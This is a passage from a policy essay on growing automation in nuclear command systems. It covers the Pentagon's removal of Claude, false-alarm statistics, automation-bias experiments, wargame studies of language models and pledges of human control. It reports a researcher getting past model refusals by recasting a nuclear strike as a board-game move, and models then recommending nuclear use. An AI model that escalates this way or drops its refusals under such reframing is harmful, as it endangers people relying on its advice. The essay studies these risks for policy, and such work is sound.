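| Support Information Network | Best protection against accidental launch, and more flexibility | Main features in the first wing, the rest by the second | "Exceptionally easy" |
| STL #4 | Two targets per missile and 64 launch options, with little change in safety | Third wing | Difficult |
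| Boeing/Bower | Most flexibility and slightly better safety | Fifth wing | No estimate |

The Boeing/Bower system consisted of small changes, but together they affected almost every part of Minuteman. The Support Information Network was easier to install because it used a communications link already planned for the silos. It added a hand-operated switch that kept the missiles disabled until a separate order arrived. The committee recommended installing it immediately.

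This was a compromise. The committee had also considered stationing someone beside each silo who would have to throw a switch before the missile could fire. The Air Force division developing Minuteman objected that this would double the operating cost over five years. Protecting the person from a nearby nuclear explosion would also have been hard.

Existing nuclear safety rules mostly governed people's conduct. The committee noted that a machine had replaced many of those people, and that changing the machine took longer than changing a human procedure. The committee believed that designers could have included all of its proposed safety features two or three years earlier.

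Collingridge's explanation, that people know too little at the start, only partly fits this case. The Air Force had asked Strategic Air Command, which would operate the missiles, for its views on the design, but had not obtained the views of the Pentagon's civilian leaders or the president's science advisers, some of whom might have spotted the problems.

The Air Force redesigned the controls so that crews could switch targets and fire missiles selectively. It also wanted to move the backup generators underground so that the missiles would stay usable for at least nine weeks after an attack, instead of six hours. According to the National Park Service, construction at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota was already too far along for that change, so the Air Force first put the generators underground in the third deployment area, in North Dakota.

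The review did not change the requirement that missiles launch within two minutes of an order. The committee did not at first see why they had to launch so quickly, since this seemed to increase the danger from an impetuous officer. It then accepted that a fast launch could save missiles from destruction, but did not weigh this benefit against the danger. According to Blair, today's missiles still take two minutes to launch.

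### Why the floppy disks lasted until 2019

Lock-in also preserves old equipment. Until 2019, the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, a network that carries messages to nuclear forces. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the system ran on IBM Series/1 computers from the 1970s and that spare parts were hard to find.

The Air Force had reasons to leave the network alone. It worked, and officers thought its age protected it from hackers, who could not reach it over the internet. The Air Force would also have had to prove that a new system was equally dependable. Even in 2019, it changed the storage without replacing the whole network. Some missile crews may have kept floppy disks for other purposes, since Time describes a program for displaying launch orders that still relies on them.

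The same forces that could make AI hard to remove from NC3 have therefore helped to keep it out. The Federation of American Scientists called this a "narrow but valuable window" for setting terms before AI is integrated. Once new systems replace the old equipment, other parts of NC3 will start to depend on them too.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, is a recent test of how hard it is to remove AI from military systems. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

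On February 27, 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Hegseth set a six-month deadline for phasing out Anthropic's products. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. A memorandum dated March 6 gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant exceptions. Applicants had to show that the work was mission-critical and directly supported national security operations, and that no viable alternative existed. They also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

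CBS News lists nuclear weapons systems among those that commanders would have to clear of Claude. This is weak evidence that those systems contained Claude, because an order covering every system would include them either way. CBS's source said Claude's main military task was sifting through intelligence reports, which is also the most likely way for a language model to influence a nuclear decision indirectly.

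Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, acknowledged in March that Claude was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop", as The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports. Staff had used Claude to build automated workflows and software agents that sorted large amounts of data, and they would lose some of that work if Claude were removed. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reports that Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven and would have to rebuild them.

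Military Times reported that some staff were deliberately slow to follow the order to replace Claude, while others prepared to go back to it if the two sides settled. For some tasks, such as searching large datasets, people went back to using Microsoft Excel. This shows that staff still knew how to do the work without Claude, but they had only been using it for a fairly short time.

Accounts differ on how the removal ended. Michael said on September 10 that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September or early October, including in operations against Iran. On October 5, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, the Pentagon announced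 that it had stopped. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* quotes Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, as saying the delay showed that such tools "are not just plug and play".

Sankar said a week later that the replacement had no operational impact, but he had a commercial reason to say so, since Maven is his company's product. The Pentagon may also still be using Claude for some purposes. Asked on November 20 whether it was using Claude at all, Michael said it was not doing so for "war activities" or for the things that Anthropic refuses to allow, but he did not rule out other uses (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

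The removal could still be temporary. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August, but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. In mid-November, the government was opposing Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The appeals court's reasoning is also relevant to dependence on suppliers. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that standard, almost any company that supplies and updates a model has some power over its military customers.

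The whole process took about seven months, during a war, which was less time than Saunders estimated for certifying a replacement system. So the Pentagon was not firmly locked in to Anthropic. Hegseth had the authority to insist, and other companies offered models that could do much of the same work. OpenAI, Google and xAI now supply the Pentagon.

But the Pentagon replaced one company's AI with another's, and nothing suggests that it reduced how much work it gave to machines. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the military needed several. Having several makes it easier to drop any one supplier, but it also removes a reason to stay in practice at working without AI, because staff can switch to another model when one becomes unavailable.

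### When reversal worked

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush ordered American nuclear bombers to stand down from alert. Since the 1950s, crews had kept some of them loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to take off within minutes. The alert ended within a day. Bush also stood down 450 older Minuteman missiles that were due for retirement.

Several things made this possible. The Soviet Union was falling apart after a failed coup that August, so a surprise attack seemed much less likely. The United States could still retaliate with submarines and newer missiles. The president could also give the order without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded with reductions of his own about a week later, which shows that rivals can adapt to restraint as well as to new weapons.

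The stand-down was also easy to make because it changed what people did without changing the machines. The bombers could still fly and the crews kept their skills, so a later president could put them back on alert. The stand-down is therefore good evidence that a fast nuclear posture can be relaxed, but weaker evidence that software can be removed once it has taken over people's work.

Two closer comparisons are Minuteman's launch switch and NORAD's decision, after the 1980 false alarms, to have its commander release every warning message. In each case, the Air Force or NORAD put a person in control of one step and left most of the automation in place, without having to rebuild the old manual system.

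That remedy works best where an order or message has to pass through a single point. It would help less where an officer receives infrared and radar readings as one merged track. Even if a new rule required her approval, she could not see whether the sensors had disagreed. She would need the separate readings and training in how to compare them. A command that had kept the old displays running beside the merged one could go back to them at once. If it had scrapped them, it might have to build and certify new ones while its officers continued to rely on the merged track.

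## Does more automation make a mistaken launch more or less likely?

Software that is hard to remove does little harm if it makes nuclear warnings more reliable, and some of it probably does. Whether it also makes a mistaken launch less likely depends on whether officers can still check it independently and on how leaders use any time it saves. Most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers have tested cadets, members of the public and language models, but nobody appears to have published a test of warning crews on the systems they use.

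### The case for automation

At the rate the Space Force reports, American crews see a possible missile event about every seven minutes, and almost all are false. If Northrop Grumman's filter did as well in daily use as in its trial, they would see one about every half hour. A tired, bored officer who has dismissed 60 false tracks during a shift may dismiss the next one out of habit, or overreact to one that looks unusual.

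Software can also find faulty equipment by comparing each sensor's readings with those of its neighbours and flagging any sensor that begins to drift. The message-tracing software that NORAD added after the false alarms of 1980 does a similar job for communications.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, suggests that AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster. If software saved two minutes before the president's decision, the president could use them to wait for more radar data.

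Too much caution about software could also be dangerous. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people tend to expect too much of a new technology at first. Later, the technology may improve faster than its reputation, so that people refuse to rely on it even after it has become dependable. Horowitz calls this a "trust gap". Officers in a warning centre who ignored good software might mistake a space launch for an attack, even though the software had correctly ruled one out.

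If these benefits are real, automation may have grown simply because officials approved one useful tool after another. The trend would look much the same if they had given in to contractors or to fear of China. The process could still count as automation creep, even if each step was an improvement by itself.

### Why an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms

Real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector would usually be wrong when it raised an alarm. Suppose a sensor catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Suppose also that a real attack comes once a century, or on one day in 36,500. That rate is a guess and may be too high.

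Over a century, the sensor would almost certainly catch the one real attack, but it would also give about 36.5 false alarms:

*chance that an alarm is real = 0.99 / (0.99 + 36.5) = about 2.6 per cent*

So the sensor is right on 99.9 per cent of days, yet about 97 per cent of its alarms are false. The table shows how some changes would affect this result. In the last row, 5 per cent of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second.

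| Arrangement | Attacks caught per century | False alarms per century | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 36.5 | 2.6% |
| One sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 0.99 | 3.65 | 21% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 0.98 | 0.04 | 96% |
| Two sensors that must agree but share some errors | 0.98 | 1.9 | 35% |

Even if a filter removed nine in ten false alarms, about four in five of the remaining alarms would still be false. An independent second sensor helps far more, but most of the benefit disappears if even a few errors have a common cause.

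Automation can therefore make a mistaken launch more likely even while it improves each sensor, if one program processes the data from both. Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have taken the 1979 false alarm for a real attack, because realistic data for a training exercise contains everything the sensors would report during an attack. That is true of an AI that received only the contaminated data, but one with a separate connection to each sensor might have detected that the sensors were reporting nothing.

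The political situation also affects how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose a crisis is so severe that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in 100. An alarm from the single sensor would then be real about 91 per cent of the time, even though the sensor is no better. A mistaken intelligence summary could be as dangerous as a faulty satellite, because a leader who wrongly believed that the country was in such a crisis would treat an alarm with a 3 per cent chance of being real as almost certainly real.

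### Untested software, deception and saved time

These calculations assume that someone knows how often the software makes mistakes. For a machine-learning detector, engineers could measure this only on simulated attacks, and Horowitz notes that they would also have to train it on simulated attacks. The detector might catch 99 per cent of these and do much worse against an enemy who attacked in a way its designers had not imagined.

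This problem is less serious for software that only recognises false tracks, because engineers can test it on plenty of real examples. If such a filter mistook an unfamiliar missile for clutter, it would miss an attack rather than cause a mistaken launch. But a government that feared missing an attack might set the software to raise the alarm more readily.

Opponents could also deceive the software. An enemy who learned what a filter discards could try to make its missiles look like that. An enemy would have less reason to fake an attack, because it might be the target of the retaliation. A third party that wanted two other countries to fight would have more reason, and Horowitz includes third parties among those who might hack or fool an early-warning algorithm. People can be fooled too, but officers at different stations may have different doubts, while copies of the same program will all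 make the same mistake.

The time that automation saves reduces the danger of a mistaken launch only if leaders use it to weigh their decision. A country that planned to ride out an attack because it had too little warning, as the Soviet Union did, could use the extra minutes to adopt launch on warning. Its risk of launching by mistake would then rise, even if its software made fewer errors than the old equipment.

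Lin draws the related conclusion that nobody can judge AI in nuclear command separately from the forces it serves. For example, a false alarm would matter less to a country with no missiles in silos. Lin does not take a position on whether to give up those missiles, which is a much larger decision than whether to buy a filter.

### What Petrov's decision proves

The best-known argument for keeping people in warning centres comes from a Soviet false alarm. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right; the satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket plumes. Petrov later said he would have expected a real attack to involve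 far more than five missiles, and did not fully trust such a new system.

Horowitz writes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. This is hard to establish. Petrov could not launch anything. His report would have gone to more senior officers, and Soviet procedure called for waiting for confirmation of an attack. But the leadership might not have followed it, and 1983 was a very tense year. A report of an attack would have been dangerous even if it didn't lead directly to a launch.

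The incident does prove that a person can reject an alarm by using knowledge that the software lacks. Oko could count missiles, but it could not assess how likely anyone was to start a nuclear war with five of them. Petrov in effect took into account how unlikely such an attack was.

The Petrov incident does not prove that people are generally better judges than machines. His reasoning would have failed if the United States had opened an attack by firing a few missiles at Soviet command posts. It was also a single case, and another officer might have passed the warning on. As Horowitz notes, Oko did not use machine learning. A better program might have recognised the sunlight and not raised the alarm, so people who want more automation can cite the incident too.

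Horowitz's worry about a future Petrov is more convincing. Petrov's system was new, and he had reason to doubt it. An officer who had worked for ten years with software that was almost never wrong might find it much harder to tell a general that it was wrong now.

### How often people follow a machine's bad advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as wing and tail shape.

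After five practice rounds with feedback, everyone judged ten more aircraft. Each aircraft was partly hidden, and people had seven or ten seconds to judge it. In most rounds a supposed teammate then offered an opinion, and people could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was correct.

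How often people changed their answers after getting the AI's advice depended on how much they already knew about the technology. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of switching, compared with 25 per cent for those with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while people who know more understand its limits. Skill at the task also mattered, as people who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

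The main results, however, count people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and so used the AI well, together with those who switched from right to wrong. The curve is therefore good evidence about who relies on AI but weaker evidence about who relies on it too much.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin separated the two in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For this comparison they used the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

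The public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9.0 per cent of these rounds, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the public followed it about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs almost equally often for both.

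Military training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment cannot show that it does. The cadets knew more about AI and identified aircraft much more accurately in practice (77 per cent correct, against 52 per cent for the public), but the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers allowed for both. The cadets had also volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did.

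The experiment's 8 per cent error rate can't be applied directly to a nuclear warning centre, where an officer has colleagues, a second kind of sensor and far more than ten seconds. But the AI in the experiment gave wrong advice about half the time, while real warning software would seldom be wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software could therefore make fewer mistakes but leave people less likely to catch the ones that remain.

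The experiments also did not cover people who miss something because a machine fails to alert them, such as an officer whose filter hides a real missile.

### When people distrust a machine that is right

The opposite error, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it is correct. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, believed they were under attack.

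A human check does not always make a mistaken attack less likely. If the crew of the Vincennes had trusted the machine more, the airliner's passengers would have been saved. But two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003, which killed three people, suggest that too much trust in the machine can also be dangerous. Horowitz and Kahn write that faults in the Patriot's automated tracking and identification contributed to both accidents, along with an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

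Kahn and colleagues report that distrust was far more common than automation bias in their experiment. By their count, the public failed to follow correct advice in 45.1 per cent of rounds and the cadets in 44.4 per cent. These figures probably overstate distrust by a wide margin, because they seem to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The analysis covers 516, so it can have left out very few of the rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed.

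Kahn and colleagues call the measure a proxy and say it cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, so the finding that training reduces automation bias but not distrust rests on weak evidence. Automation bias and distrust still call for different remedies. Telling officers to be more sceptical of software would have helped with the Patriots, but it might have made the Vincennes crew even less willing to rely on it.

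### Language models as crisis leaders

American commanders want AI to help with intelligence and planning, and a language model used for either could be biased towards escalation without anyone noticing. Several researchers have looked for this bias by having models play national leaders or advise them.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early test, but it used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 and is now mainly of historical interest. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in longer games. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision in four languages. The broadest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for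 Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, which collected about 380,000 answers to questions about nuclear policy from eight American and Chinese models.

| Study | Situation | How often models chose nuclear options |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight invented nations, all run by the same model, interact for 14 days | At most 0.21% of actions for four models trained to avoid harm; about 7% for GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training |
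| Payne | Two invented nuclear superpowers play 21 games | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games; all-out nuclear war three times |
| Touchent | A nuclear-armed nation decides whether to strike a rival that cannot retaliate | 0 to 100% of runs, depending on the model, scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | A model recommends one of five responses in 76 crisis scenarios | Nuclear threat or use in 8 to 23% of answers; actual use in under 2% |

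The rates vary so widely partly because the studies used different rules. Rivera and colleagues used three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and let models choose from 27 kinds of action, including trade talks. All the models built up their armed forces, and none showed a clear trend towards de-escalation, but nuclear attacks were rare among the kinds of models that companies sell.

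Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that used a nuclear weapon may simply have been playing well. Two of the three all-out wars also came from a rule that randomly made some actions more extreme than the model had chosen. Still, no model ever picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

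Touchent went further and made launching the winning move every time. He told each model that its leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. Four of the nine models then launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every scenario and language. This shows that these four will pursue a goal they are given in a game, but a real leader would seldom face a decision with so few reasons for restraint.

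### Deadlines, wording and repeated questions

The changes in a model's behaviour may be more informative than the overall rates. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time when it had no deadline and in every game when it had one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have contributed. But a decision about a missile warning always has a deadline, and a model that seemed restrained in a test without one might not be restrained then.

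Small changes in instructions can matter as much. In Touchent's scenario where the nuclear-armed side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent told the model to write out all its analysis in English, the rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the model was told to write the analysis in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 per cent. An officer who added a harmless-looking request for fuller reasoning could therefore get very different advice.

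Jensen and colleagues found smaller effects from wording. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by four to eight percentage points for three of the eight models. The country being advised had a larger effect. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be realistic, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

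The models' answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation. For 24 per cent, the same model sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended actual nuclear use most often.

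### Comparisons with people, and with real warning systems

None of the four studies included human players, so they cannot show that models are more dangerous than people in the same position. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but they did not test this. Jensen and colleagues wanted to compare models with experts but left this for later work, partly because experts disagree so much that the comparison would need many of them.

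In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive, but Touchent quotes milder wording from the study, that their responses "can be more aggressive". The game had no nuclear options, so it offers little guidance on whether people or models would be quicker to use nuclear weapons.

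The simulations provide even less evidence about the software in a warning centre, which labels tracks as missiles or clutter and does not choose between peace and war. None of the four studies gave a model ambiguous infrared and radar data and asked whether an attack was real. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their list of responses left out asking for more information, which is often the best response to a doubtful alarm. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately.

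The results are more relevant to a model that helps staff prepare options for a president. General Cotton wanted to deliver those options in a couple of minutes, which would leave little time to ask the model the same question five times. If the model proposed a nuclear threat on one run and diplomacy on the next, the president's list would depend on which run the staff happened to use.

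## Promises of human control, and rules that could halt the creep

Several of the promises governments have made about AI and nuclear weapons cover only the final decision, so officials could keep them while machines took over most of the work leading up to it. For example, a president who chooses from a list of options that software drafted still makes the final decision.

### What the United States and its allies promised

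In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration made one of the broadest pledges, promising that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters most for automation creep because it could cover early warning and the advice a president receives.

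Britain, France and the United States made almost the same promise in a 2022 working paper for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They said they would maintain "human control and involvement" in such actions. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI, so the promise should also apply to older rule-based software.

American officials then tried to win wider support for this wording by putting it in a draft of the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, a voluntary set of principles that any government could endorse. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials from states without nuclear weapons had questioned the wording because they feared that a promise of human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look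 legitimate.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This added China to the states that had made such a commitment, but the statement did not cover the steps that inform the decision or carry it out.

A month later, Congress added its own statement of policy in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. It says that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", which it lists as the working of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle that people must act to carry it out. The section does not ban any particular system. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further on launch by barring the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system.

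The Congressional Research Service updated its primer on NC3 in January 2026, after the next defence act became law. The primer still cites section 1638 for Congress's position on AI, and cites the newer act only for a report on airborne command posts. This suggests, but does not prove, that the newer act left the position unchanged.

A later administration can drop the promises made in a posture review. In August 2026, Admiral Correll said that AI would not replace people for key decisions. This was a weaker promise than the one in the 2022 review, though a remark in a speech does not change policy.

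### Russia, and the votes of 2025 and 2026

Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". That left open what Russia might do once the technology improved. Russia took a firmer position in its paper for the 2026 NPT review conference. According to Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow*, Russia wrote that it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" and that its president decides whether to use them.

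But Russia and other nuclear states have resisted writing human control into international texts. On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, its first on AI in NC3. It demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over their NC3 systems, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

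The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The resolution is not legally binding.

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) sets out the reasons these governments gave. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Britain, France and the United States complained that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China gave a similar reason. Pakistan said the text overlooked risks outside NC3 and differences in how countries run their systems.

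None of them argued for letting a machine decide. But Britain and France voted against a resolution whose demand sounds much like their own promise. One difference is that the resolution covers whole systems, while their promise covers only "critical" actions, and they can decide which actions are critical.

The United States also changed its position on wider rules for military AI. It supported a general resolution on the subject in 2024 but opposed its successor in 2025, warning that it could lead to a "global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

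Supporters of human control tried again at the NPT review conference in the spring of 2026. One draft called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons. Elbahtimy (2026) found in *One Day To Go* that the next draft replaced this with a mention of discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. The original idea had broad support, including from Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea, but Russia called it unnecessary.

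*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) concludes that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. One deletion is weak evidence for that. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts, and a conference that works by consensus may drop a sentence because of a single objection. The conference then failed to agree on any final document, mainly because of a dispute over Iran (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*), so keeping the sentence would not have made it a commitment.

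In the latest appeal, on December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but all nine boycotted the meeting, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports.

### What "in the loop" means

A person is usually said to be "in the loop" if a machine has to wait for them before it acts, and "on the loop" if the machine acts while they watch and can stop it. Neither term covers what the person has to know. Su and colleagues add that no government has fully explained which actions are "critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision.

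Governments have been more specific about conventional weapons that select and attack targets on their own. A 2024 UN report on their discussions lists what a human operator needs:

- enough information about the weapon and the situation to comply with international law;
- the ability to exercise judgement;
- the power to limit the weapon's tasks, targets and area of operation;
- the power to change its mission, interrupt it or switch it off.

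The requirement for information would be the most useful one in a nuclear warning centre. An officer who types in a confidence level is in the loop by the ordinary definition. But if a filter has hidden some tracks from her and a merged display conceals a disagreement between sensors, she may not have enough information to judge the alarm. Governments have not agreed to apply this standard to nuclear weapons, and they disagree about it even for conventional ones. The Pentagon prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Russia rejects discussing degrees of human involvement at all.

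### Testing the promises on one case

Suppose a government installs two programs. One removes missile tracks that it classifies as false, so the officers who watch for attacks never see them. The other ranks possible responses to an attack, and aides show the president the top three. The president can choose any response or none, and no machine can send a launch order.

| Text | What it covers | Status | Do the programs break it? |
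|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Biden administration policy | Perhaps |
| British, French and US paper, 2022 | The same kinds of action in all three countries | Voluntary | Perhaps |
| US-China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Voluntary | No |
| Section 1638, US defence act for 2025 | Weapons, checks on orders, and human action to carry them out | Statement of policy in law | Probably not |
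| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | NC3 systems as a whole | Not binding | Perhaps |
| Russian paper, 2026 | "Decisive" human involvement, with the president deciding | National statement | Probably not |

The US-China statement is the clearest case, because the president still decides. Section 1638 could apply if "nuclear safeguards" included accurate warning, but its three examples all concern the weapons or the launch order.

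The 2022 wording is harder to apply because it supports two readings. A critic could say that removing a track is critical to informing the president and that no human took part. The government could reply that officers had approved the filter beforehand, could switch it off and still gave the president their own assessment. The ranking program is easier to defend because aides handle its list, even if they only pass it on. The resolution is similarly unclear because it does not define "oversight".

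A government could meet a fairly strict reading of a promise of human control with a modest amount of work. At the rate American crews see possible missile events, a filter that performed as well as Northrop Grumman's did in its trial would hide about 5,200 tracks a month. An officer who spent a minute on each could check them all in just under three hours a day. These checks might reveal a recurring flaw in the filter within days, but they would come too late to correct a mistake made during an attack.

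A promise to keep the final decision under human control covers selecting and executing a response, but the known growth in American automation has been in combining and assessing data. A country could fully keep the US-China promise and still have a warning officer like the hypothetical one whose three independent sources became one.

The promise still has some value. It would rule out the automatic trigger that Soviet engineers designed for Perimeter, and it gives officials something to cite against a similar proposal. Two analysts quoted by Su and colleagues call such commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" unless they come with benchmarks and a system of governance. This criticism is fair when applied to creep but too harsh when applied to automatic launch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational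 safeguards.

### Reviewing the total

If creep happens because each office judges only its own purchase, the most direct remedy is for someone to judge all the purchases together. Shanahan wants the leaders of nuclear states to order a study of AI throughout nuclear command and in the conventional sensors, intelligence systems and networks around it.

In the defence act for 2022, the US Congress ordered an independent review of nuclear weapons, NC3 and attack warning, to reduce the risk of unauthorised or inadvertent use. Su and colleagues suggest that any future "fail-safe" review should consider failures of AI models. Congress also requires annual assessments of NC3's budget and its resistance to cyberattack. It could also ask each year for a list of tasks that had passed from people to machines since the previous year.

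The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends a standard way to assess AI in NC3. Testers would see how a system worked when its operators were tired, distracted or under pressure. The memo also recommends adding AI specialists to the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body of senior officials that endorses military requirements for nuclear weapons.

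This would improve the assessment of each system, but most of the tests the memo describes would still cover one system at a time. The memo would also put STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office in charge of applying the framework. Defence Secretary Hegseth has told the AI office to rank projects by speed and impact, so it would have a reason to approve them quickly, and an independent reviewer would be better placed to reject them.

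Secrecy is a serious obstacle to a full review. A complete map of where software could mislead a president would be valuable to a foreign spy, and few reviewers would have clearance to see every part. Shanahan also concedes that no current simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis. A review could still reveal that two supposedly independent sources depended on the same program, even though it could not prove that the system was safe.

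### Comparing AI with simpler fixes

The Federation's framework would measure how often a model produces made-up information and how well it resists attack. Officials should also ask whether the job could be done as well without AI. A rule requiring that comparison would help buyers who know less than the seller, and would give an office ordered to adopt AI a legitimate reason to choose something else.

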